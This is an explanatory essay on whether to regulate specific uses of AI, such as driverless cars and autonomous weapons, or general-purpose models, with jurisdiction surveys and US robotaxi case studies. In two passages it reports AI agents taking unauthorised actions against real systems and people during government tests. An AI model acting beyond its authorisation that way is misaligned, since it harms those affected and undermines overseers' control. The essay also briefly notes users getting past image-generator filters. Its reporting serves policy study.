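# Regulating narrow AI, such as self-driving cars and military drones, versus regulating general AI

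## What narrow and general AI mean, and how each can be regulated

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by writing rules for a particular use, such as driving a car, screening tenants or selecting a military target. They can also regulate general AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, regardless of how people use them.

Rules for particular uses of AI are older than rules for general models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, regulators dealt with AI in hiring, lending, housing and public benefits through each sector's rules. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries ran in 2023, produced the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by AI systems' capabilities, according to *Mapping General-Purpose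 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The European Union followed with a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act also contains rules for particular uses, so a government can do both, and much of the dispute is about which kind of rule it should mainly rely on.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists playing chess and ranking web search results as examples. General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

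Developers build a narrow AI system for a specific task, such as predicting who will repay a loan. For a credit-scoring system, they collect records of past loans and train the system until its predictions match the known outcomes. They then test it on records they held back from training and count how often it is right. Another team with the same records can repeat the test. The lender often works with the developers while they build the system, so both know what it is for. As Wang and colleagues point out, they can therefore foresee most of the harm it might do, such as turning down one ethnic group more often than another.

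GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2025, was developed differently. A language model first learns to predict missing words in a huge amount of text. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Through this training, the model forms an internal representation of language that it can use for tasks nobody trained it to do. Developers then refine it with further examples and feedback. Testing is harder because there is no single task to test. Evaluators give the model sets of questions on reasoning, coding or science, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between such scores and performance at real work "often quite tenuous".

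Companies also sell narrow and general AI differently. A lender buys a credit-scoring system for that one task. GPT-5 reached the public inside ChatGPT, a product that combined several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers also sell direct access to their models, so one company can build a customer-service chatbot on another's model. That company doesn't have to know how the developer built the model, and the developer doesn't have to know what it will be used for.

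AGI is harder to define. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and divide human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth 10 percent of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the method still treats AGI as a matter of degree, reached at 100 percent. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises, grades systems separately on how well they perform and how many tasks they can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as a standard, on the ground that it is not general either. A legislature that wanted to write AGI into a statute would first have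 to choose among these tests.

The phrase "general AI" can mislead because older policy papers use it to mean AGI. The American Action Forum's *Primer*, from around 2019, described general AI as able to handle any task "like a human" and said it was far from being achieved. In current debates about regulation, the phrase usually refers to general-purpose models, which already exist.

### Generality as a matter of degree

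Many systems fall between clearly narrow and clearly general AI. Waymo's driverless taxis count as narrow AI because they only drive, but some of the technology behind them is more general. Waymo (2026) describes a driving system that processes sensor data quickly for moment-to-moment control and uses vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to reason more slowly about unusual scenes. The Decoder reported in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that Waymo adapted its simulator from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model of how the world looks and moves.

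The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, even though predicting the structures of biological molecules sounds like one task, because researchers can adapt such models to several jobs, including designing new molecules. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a similar model, ESM3, is general-purpose under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) observes, doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough.

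Other governments draw the boundary differently or not at all, so the same model can be covered by a rule in one place but not in another. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Seventeen had some definition of general-purpose AI or a related category such as generative AI. In fifteen of those, a model is covered if it fits a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable trigger and let an authority designate a model. More than two-thirds of the 52 definitions did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the core of the idea. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in the sample imposed duties without defining the class of AI. California, which was not in the sample, covers only frontier models, which its Senate Bill 53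 of 2025 defines as general models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

### What a rule attaches to

A rule's regulatory target is the thing it applies to. If a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, a rule could target that use, the product, the model or the company that made the model, and the choice determines who has to do what.

A rule on uses would apply to the bank, because the rule covers lending. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, was a rule of this type. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI, narrow or general, materially affected people's access to services such as banking, insurance or education. A rule on products would apply to whoever sells the loan-sorting software. Drug regulation works this way, since the authority approves a particular drug for sale.

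A rule on models would apply to the developer, possibly long before any bank became a customer. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A rule on companies would also apply to the developer, but would cover its conduct as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering any firm that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. Such a rule could govern how the firm guards its technical secrets, vets its staff and uses its own models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does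 after it leaves the factory.

Whatever a law targets, it needs a boundary, and boundaries that are easy to measure seldom match exactly what lawmakers care about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises of this kind. A compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and catch a large climate model. A spending threshold exempts start-ups, including any that build something hazardous. When a law targets uses of AI, it can be hard to define what counts as a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the Texas bill might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

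### Laws, standards and ways of checking

A law, or statute, comes from a legislature. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency issues under powers granted by statute. (In the EU, "regulation" can also mean a law that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act.) An engineering standard is a technical document, usually from an expert body, on how to build or test something. Companies may ignore it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, but even a voluntary standard can have legal effect. Under the EU AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues explain, a company that follows certain officially published standards is legally presumed to comply.

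Rules also differ in how much freedom they leave engineers. A performance standard sets a result, such as the distance within which a car travelling at a given speed must stop. A design standard prescribes the means, such as a certain kind of brake pedal. For a driverless car, a limit on crashes per million miles would be a performance standard, and a requirement to fit a steering wheel would be a design standard. The performance standard leaves room for inventions, but somebody must be able to measure the result. An inspector can check for a steering wheel by looking, but requiring one may make little sense in a driverless car.

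Someone then has to decide whether the product meets the rule. Under self-certification, which the United States uses for new cars, the maker declares that it does, and the regulator checks afterwards and can order a recall. Under type approval, which the EU and Britain use, an authority must approve the design before the maker may sell it. Products reach the market later under type approval, and the authority has to understand the technology in time to judge it.

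Type approval is one form of control before release. The alternative is liability after harm, where the injured person sues and a court decides who pays. Liability does not require officials to predict what will go wrong, but courts generally hold a maker responsible only for harm it could have foreseen. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues expect this limit to matter more for general-purpose AI, because its uses are so varied and a court may struggle to separate the original model's faults from those that another company introduced by adapting it. They also note that compensation may be a poor remedy for catastrophic or irreversible damage. But early control is risky too. Officials who act before the evidence is in may choose useless or harmful rules, while officials who wait may leave people exposed, a problem the *International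 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma".

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it can support a decision to release the system. For a driverless taxi, the claim might be that it can carry passengers safely in one city in dry weather. The developer would support this with crash records, simulations and proof that the car stops safely when a sensor fails. A regulator can demand a safety case, or a company can write one for its own managers. The argument is manageable because it covers only the stated use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer has to argue for something more limited, for instance that the model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

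### How much the human still does

Rules for cars and for weapons often depend on how much is left to a person. For cars the usual scale comes from an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

- At Level 0 the human does all the driving.
- At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both, while the driver supervises throughout.
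- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 it needs no such person, though it still works only under set conditions, such as within one city.
- At Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could.

Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4 on the driving automation scale published by SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE labels the document that defines the scale a "recommended practice" and has revised it several times since 2014, so a law that copies one edition can become outdated when the next is published.

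Writers commonly distinguish three levels of human control over weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. An autonomous weapon system is commonly understood as a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. That definition covers the second and third levels, though the Pentagon has its own legal definitions. The labels are rough, since a supervisor counts as on the loop with either two seconds or ten minutes to stop an attack.

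Cars, weapons and general models raise the same three questions: what to regulate, who should oversee it, and whether law or engineering standards should come first.

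## The case for regulating uses of AI instead of AI in general

In 2017, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made an early version of this case in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. At the time, Elon Musk was calling for government oversight of AI, and the lawyer Matthew Scherer had proposed an agency to certify AI programs as safe. The Etzionis opposed any across-the-board limit on AI development, even one that researchers imposed on themselves. They thought governments should instead look closely at particular applications, above all autonomous weapons.

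### The argument in 2017

The Etzionis pointed out that AI has no single definition. Some people use the term for a machine that could pass as human in conversation, and others for any software that learns from large amounts of data. A law on AI in general would have to pick one definition. For this point, they relied on the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project whose expert panels report about every five years. *Policy and Legal Considerations*, part of AI100's 2016 report, concluded that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided" because AI "isn't any one thing".

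Oren Etzioni, who co-wrote the essay, had also sat on the panel it cited. The panel rejected a single set of rules for all AI, but it was not against new rules. It said industries would need "distinct, appropriate, regulations" for software containing AI, and Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Prospects and Recommendations for Public Policy*, another part of the same report, expected "new or retooled laws".

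Its other reason, which the Etzionis adopted, was that risks differ from one field to another. A diagnostic program can miss a tumour, a lending program can discriminate by postcode, and a drone can hit an aircraft. American agencies already divided regulation by field, as AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future* describes. The Food and Drug Administration regulated medical AI, including how engineers developed the software, and the Federal Aviation Administration made operators keep their drones in sight and away from airports.

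The Etzionis also argued that broad limits would cost money and lead to more deaths, because AI already helped doctors detect cancer, aircraft avoid collisions and rescuers find people in aerial footage of disaster zones. They cited a trial in which a robot and human surgeons each sewed up a cut intestine. The robot's stitches were better, although surgeons stepped in during 40 percent of its attempts. The Etzionis thought international limits would be hard to arrange because governments, companies and universities in many countries were already doing the research.

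Privacy law provides some evidence of the harm bad rules can do. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a comparison of the United States with four European countries. Spain and France had strict, detailed rules, and companies there focused on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals, backed by transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there were more likely to hire privacy specialists and take responsibility for privacy. Since the laws that worked were broad, the comparison is evidence against overly detailed rules, not general ones.

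The Etzionis' remaining premise was that machines, however intelligent, "have no goals or motivations of their own". A driverless car has none of the desires that a prisoner may act on once released, and they could not see why driverless cars "would unite to march on Washington". They concluded that the prospect of AI escaping human control was too speculative to justify limits on research. The White House took a similar view in a report that described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI and estimated that general AI was decades away. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the report in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

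The Etzionis made an exception for autonomous weapons. They thought it sensible to pause development until countries had agreed on limits, as countries had done for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But they admitted that those treaties cover things that are fairly easy to identify, whereas nearly all weapons software has some autonomy, so they suggested exploring a ban on fully autonomous weapons only. The application they most wanted to restrict thus posed the same difficulty of definition that they had raised against general rules.

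### Whether existing law is enough

Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist at North Dakota State University, argued in the same year that existing traffic, aviation and liability law was enough. On this view, a driverless car must obey the speed limit like any other car, a drone must stay out of restricted airspace like any other aircraft, and anyone hurt by either can sue. Legislators do not have to define AI, because the law applies to what the machine does on the road or in the air.

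Oren Etzioni took a position between Straub's and that of people who wanted a new regulator. *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, in Communications of the ACM, proposed leaving research alone and letting existing agencies regulate applications, since a single AI agency would "probably be unworkable". If a driverless car crashed, its owner would be responsible first, and the manufacturer would share the blame for any defect. But Etzioni also offered five guidelines, some of which went beyond the law of the time. For example, he said that nobody should build AI weapons and that chatbots should disclose that they are not human. He also wanted AI systems to keep or reveal confidential information only with the source's approval, which he said would require new US legislation.

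Stanford's AI100 panel found weaknesses in relying only on existing law. Liability generally covers only foreseeable harm, so the panel warned that a court may find nobody liable when an AI system causes harm its makers could not foresee, leaving a blameless victim to bear the loss. To be licensed, a surgeon must pass medical exams, but the panel could not tell who would have to pass them if a robot removed an appendix by itself.

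Straub's argument is strongest where a machine takes over a job that the law already regulates closely. It is weaker where the law assumes a licensed human is doing the job, and is of little help where AI makes possible something no agency oversees. Oren Etzioni conceded that such applications would probably appear, and left it to society to spot them early and find an agency to oversee each one.

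### Why rules on general models can be shallow

After ChatGPT appeared, legislators began to write rules for general-purpose models, and the argument for regulating uses needed updating. Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose AI brings new dangers, but they argue that its generality makes it a poor target for regulation.

Supporters of regulating uses first point to how varied the uses of AI are. Narrow systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all help someone make decisions about people, so legislators can give them common rules, such as a ban on discrimination or a right to an explanation. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but people also use it to write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix software. These uses can cause problems whose remedies have almost nothing in common, since a story may be unsuitable for a child, a legal draft may contain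 invented facts, and code may let in hackers.

Wang and colleagues think tests before release often miss the danger of an AI model, because so much depends on how other companies adapt the model and who uses it. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, for instance, would have made developers judge whether a model could cause critical harm before they knew what others would build with it.

General-purpose AI also involves more areas of law than narrow AI, which mostly raised questions of fairness, privacy and due process. General-purpose AI has added copyright, defamation, fraud by voice cloning, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Experts in these fields work in very different ways. Copyright lawyers have spent decades developing tests for originality and fair use, while officials who guard against biological weapons restrict dangerous materials before anyone has done harm. Wang and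 colleagues fear that a single AI law would push the relevant specialists aside.

Finally, several companies may have shaped the finished product, which makes it hard to assign blame. American courts generally hold a supplier of parts liable if the part was defective or if the supplier played a substantial role in fitting it into the product. This rule depends on a judge being able to tell the part from the whole. Further training of an AI model makes that harder, so lawsuits take longer and cost more.

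Wang and colleagues conclude that rules on general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A rule that covers every use of a model can rely only on the technical features those uses share, such as the model's size or training computation, and these are a poor guide to harm. A rule on tenant screening can require a landlord to explain why an applicant was turned down, but a rule on the underlying model also covers uses with no landlord or applicant, so it can require only something more abstract, such as a general risk assessment.

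Legislators can make the opposite mistake by applying a rule designed for narrow AI to all AI. New Mexico's House Bill 60, drafted in 2025, called for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A bank can list the factors in a credit score, such as income and existing debts, but nobody can give a comparable list for a paragraph written by a language model.

A rule that targets a technique also gives companies a reason to switch to another one. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified organisms. It targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, in which scientists insert or change particular genes. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained commercially useful traits. The resulting crops fell outside the law, though they may be as risky as the regulated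 ones or riskier. If the law had targeted the crops' properties, switching methods would not have helped producers avoid it.

Developers could avoid a compute threshold in a similar way if they can reach the same abilities with less training, or by improving a smaller model after training. Wang and colleagues note that some developers have already done so. The comparison with crops is weaker where the most capable models still need enormous amounts of computation, because developers then have no ready substitute for the regulated method.

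### When rules on the technology are justified

Wang and colleagues do not rule out technical rules altogether. They would allow them as a last resort, on three conditions.

Regulating a technology in general is justified only if rules on its uses would be impractical for the risk in question. Radioactive contamination from nuclear power, for example, can be so severe and lasting that governments control access to nuclear material and prescribe safety procedures for each plant, rather than waiting to punish whoever causes an accident.

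The harm must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. One example is fake sexual images of real people, which anyone can produce instantly and cheaply with an image generator and which are difficult to remove afterwards. A government could regulate use by punishing people who make such images, and it could also regulate the technology by requiring image generators to have filters that block them. Users have found ways around existing filters, so requiring filters would not guarantee prevention either.

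Lastly, the rule must do more good than harm. Some American states and cities have banned facial recognition because they judged that its threat to privacy and potential for wrongful arrests outweigh its usefulness. For AI that might help someone make a biological weapon, regulators would have to weigh the lives at risk against the same models' value to medical research.

These conditions are demanding, and they conflict in the cases that matter most. Wang and colleagues want evidence that a harm is plausible, but acknowledge that catastrophes have little or no historical record for calculating their probability. This is the evidence dilemma again, and much of the disagreement over general-purpose models is about how much evidence should be enough. Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are already plausible could accept all three conditions and still support strict rules for the most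 capable models.

### Arguments for regulating models directly

Some dangers come from the model itself, regardless of the product that uses it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and later safety training, both of which the developer controls. If a model has this ability, every application built on it inherits the ability. A regulator who inspects a single application may never notice the ability, because one model serves many purposes.

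A model can also do damage before anyone has deployed it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers, one of them OpenAI, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. A rule on cars or banking would not have applied, since no car maker or bank was involved. A law could treat testing as a regulated use, but it would then apply to the developer and look much like a rule on models.

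Wang and colleagues give a partial answer for biological weapons by looking at everything an attacker needs besides AI. An attacker has to turn an idea into genetic data, make a live pathogen from it, grow and test the pathogen, and release it. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories, and these measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI, and whichever model they use. Wang and colleagues recognise that the measures may weaken if AI finds a route through materials that nobody controls. This answer also does little against attacks that happen entirely on computers, because they involve no pathogens to secure.

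Regulating developers is also efficient because there are so few of them. Wang and colleagues report that training a large general-purpose model takes roughly 100 times more computation than training earlier systems did. As a result, thousands of businesses depend on a handful of suppliers. A developer that fixes a fault in a model can protect all its customers at once. Otherwise, each hospital, school and law firm would have to find the fault and work around it, usually without access to the model's inner workings.

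This advantage depends on where the regulator is and how the developer releases the model. The most advanced developers are mostly in the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues point out that other governments cannot license or tax them. Those governments can more easily regulate the businesses that use the models. Regulators also cannot control a model through its developer once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then copy and alter it. This is a reason both to act before release and to keep some rules on the use of models already released.

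Compensation is a poor remedy for irreversible harm, so the possibility of such harm strengthens the case for acting early. Wang and colleagues accept that regulation through technology can make an act impossible, whereas a law on use would only make it illegal. But their doubts about testing still apply. A check before release helps only if it can detect the danger, and an unreliable one may give people false confidence.

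Finally, sector regulators leave gaps between them. In 2016, the AI100 panel noted one such gap: engineers often assemble software from general-purpose components. The panel thought it unreasonable to hold every component maker to the standards of medical software, but also unreasonable to allow unregulated components in safety-critical machines. It did not say how to resolve this, and general-purpose models have since made the problem much larger. In 2021, a second panel, in AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, pointed to social media as an area with no clear regulator.

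Even a regulated sector can have gaps in reporting. A financial supervisor may require banks to report data breaches, service failures and suspicious transactions. Schwab and colleagues observe that a bank may not have to report a serious AI failure that causes none of these. They also found no body responsible for combining reports from different sectors, so the same fault could appear in banks, hospitals and courts without anyone connecting the cases.

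Governments can close some of these gaps without regulating models. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, and India has added AI-assisted attacks to the cyber incidents that organisations must report within six hours. But each fix covers one known problem, and a sector regulator is less likely to anticipate an AI ability that nobody in its field has used yet.

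### What twenty jurisdictions have chosen

Schwab and colleagues' survey gives some indication of how governments divide the work in practice. They searched official sources in June and July 2026 for "instruments", a term covering statutes, draft bills, agency guidance and national strategies. An instrument qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a related class, or dealt with a risk specific to such models. From each they took provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing and verification, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. A section normally counted as one provision, however long it was. They classed an instrument as sectoral if it governed one field, such as banking, and as horizontal if it dealt with AI wherever people used it.

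Of the 101 instruments, 25 covered a single sector. These contained 97 of the 382 provisions, or about a quarter. Financial services had the most provisions, with 21, followed by digital services with 17 and criminal law with 12. All 25 instruments came from ten of the jurisdictions, and the other ten had only instruments that apply across sectors.

An instrument that covers AI in every sector can still put its duties on the businesses that use it, so the remaining three-quarters did not necessarily regulate models. Across the whole sample, 43 provisions on testing applied to businesses deploying AI and 40 to those providing it. The prohibitions focused more on uses: 90 banned or restricted a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. Governments have thus often regulated uses through laws about AI in general, a combination that the 2017 debate largely overlooked.

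The count also cannot test Straub's claim about existing law, because the survey excluded ordinary traffic codes and product-liability statutes, which apply to driverless cars, unless they addressed general-purpose AI. The survey also left out the United States, China and everything to do with defence. Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Only 85 of the 382 provisions were in binding law, so the number of provisions does not measure their strength.

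In their survey, Schwab and colleagues judged 15 of the 21 provisions in the five financial instruments enforceable, even though none of the instruments was a statute. A bank already answers to its supervisor, and if it ignores guidance it can expect questions at their next meeting. Agencies can use that relationship without waiting for a legislature. But only 25 of the 97 sectoral provisions applied to providers. Just four of those involved testing the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four was enforceable.

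### How the 2017 premises have fared

The premise that risks differ by domain has held up best. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice and a self-driving car that fails to detect a cyclist still need different rules and inspectors, and this has become more obvious as AI has grown more varied.

The premise that AI is too hard to define has held up only partly. Governments still disagree about what AI or general-purpose AI is, but the EU and South Korea have shown that legislators can pick out a class of powerful models without settling the question. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and adds two further conditions. A model between the two thresholds can therefore face special duties in the EU but no equivalent duties in South Korea. This difference is a nuisance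 for developers, but a much smaller problem than having no workable definition.

The Etzionis' warning about lost benefits is still a fair objection to stopping AI research, which is what they mainly argued against. It has less force against rules confined to the largest models. Most of the benefits they listed, including cancer detection, collision avoidance and fraud detection, came from narrow systems that would fall below a high compute threshold. Their point about the international spread of research has also weakened for the most advanced models, because so few companies can now build them.

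Predictions about the pace of AI progress have held up poorly. In its policy chapter, AI100's 2016 panel predicted gradual advances without sudden jumps in technique, and the White House thought general AI was decades away. General-purpose models were in wide use within seven years, though they are not the same as AGI. In 2021 AI100 still considered it too early to settle on cross-industry rules. According to a notice on the page of Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), AI100's third report, announced that November, found that the technology "has outrun both expectations and governance".

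The claim that machines have no motives of their own is now a weaker reason for leaving general AI unregulated. A regulator's concern is whether an AI agent may do harmful things that nobody asked it to do, even if philosophers still dispute whether it wants anything. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unauthorised actions across ten evaluation runs. The Etzionis had treated loss of control as a subject for conferences and workshops, but developers and government testers now have to plan for it whenever they give a capable agent access to real systems.

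## Self-driving cars in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles

A company can run driverless taxis in the United States without first getting federal approval for the driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, writes standards for new cars, and makers certify that their cars comply. States decide who may drive, and some have extended that power to software. Self-driving cars are therefore a practical test of Straub's claim that existing law can deal with narrow AI.

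### From the factory to the road

Congress gave NHTSA its power to set safety standards in 1966. The standards cover things like braking, lighting and crash protection. None covers how well a car drives, because humans did the driving and states tested them. Waymo built its first large driverless fleet by adding sensors, computers and a driving system to electric Jaguars that already met the standards. No federal standard applied to the system's driving decisions.

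A car without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify, because some standards were written for cars with a human driver. The maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption. The usual commercial exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and the maker has to show, for instance, that they are as safe overall as cars that meet the standards. Nuro, a delivery company, received the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in 2020.

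Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, at first tried to do without an exemption. In 2022, it certified that its vehicle, which has no driving controls, met federal standards that were decades old. NHTSA doubted this and opened an investigation. In August 2025, about three years after the certification, the agency closed the investigation and granted an exemption that let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads. In return, Zoox had to stop claiming that the vehicle complied. The exemption did not allow a commercial service, so Zoox also applied for one that would.

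Once the cars are on the road, NHTSA relies heavily on what companies tell it. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, the most serious within five days. The order doesn't cover traffic violations or near misses. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, NHTSA may learn of it only from a police officer, a parent or the company.

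When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a deeper engineering analysis and then a request for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can order a recall, but it has to identify a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and the company can challenge the order in court. Most companies start a recall before the agency orders one. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, which the company may finish before it files the paperwork. NHTSA can't suspend a company's licence to drive because it doesn't issue those licences.

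States can require permits for self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Texas required no special permit for years, but in 2026 driverless operators began to need state authorisation. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on the law after one Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another had driven into floodwater.

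Straub was right that the rules of the road would carry over to driverless cars, but enforcement had to change because police write traffic tickets to the driver. In California, officers had no one to ticket for a driverless car's violations until July 2026, when a state law passed in 2024 began letting them send the company a notice of noncompliance.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel.

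The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published its findings in 2019. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched back and forth. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would continue into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

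The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. It had also set Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving. In both decisions, Uber assumed that the safety driver would step in, but Vasquez was watching a television show on a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

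The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

NHTSA had little to enforce, because no federal standard required a driving system to recognise or track pedestrians. The agency had invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety, but Uber had not done so before the crash. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but NHTSA did not do so. Arizona's governor, who had encouraged Uber to test there, suspended its testing eight days after Herzberg's death.

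Liability law worked in that Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. But before the crash, nobody outside Uber had to review the one-second pause or the disabled brakes. If a regulator had required a safety case, Uber would have had to write down that its emergency plan depended on one person paying attention for hours at a time. An official might still have accepted the plan, but would have had the chance to object.

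### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all the permits that California required. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

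A driverless car should normally get out of traffic after a minor collision. Here the system mistook the impact for a blow to the side of the car and did not detect that a person was trapped underneath, so it followed the routine for a minor collision and caused further serious injury. Few people would have thought to test for such an event before release.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met state and federal officials that day, they played or tried to play a video of the crash, but did not describe what happened after the car first stopped. The DMV said that it saw only the first part of the video and learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate reported later that staff had meant to let the video show what happened without describing it themselves, and that poor internet connections had interrupted it in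 some meetings. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, partly because it believed that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

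California had more control over Cruise than Arizona had over Uber in 2018, because Cruise needed a state permit that California could withdraw. California took three weeks to do so, in large part because it did not know the facts. NHTSA could demand a report and later punish a false one, but it had no cars, cameras or inspectors of its own at the scene. A regulator that checks safety after release needs honest data from the companies it regulates, which have a reason to withhold it.

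### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo reported its faults and usually repaired them within weeks, so its record tests a different part of the system: whether the repairs worked.

American drivers in both directions must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how its cars came to break this rule. The driving system had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while children might still have been crossing, because the system classified the cars as blocking the bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November. Waymo's internal safety board decided in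 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether an earlier repair had worked. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is only modest evidence of improvement, since police cite only violations that they see or that someone records. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was inadequate.

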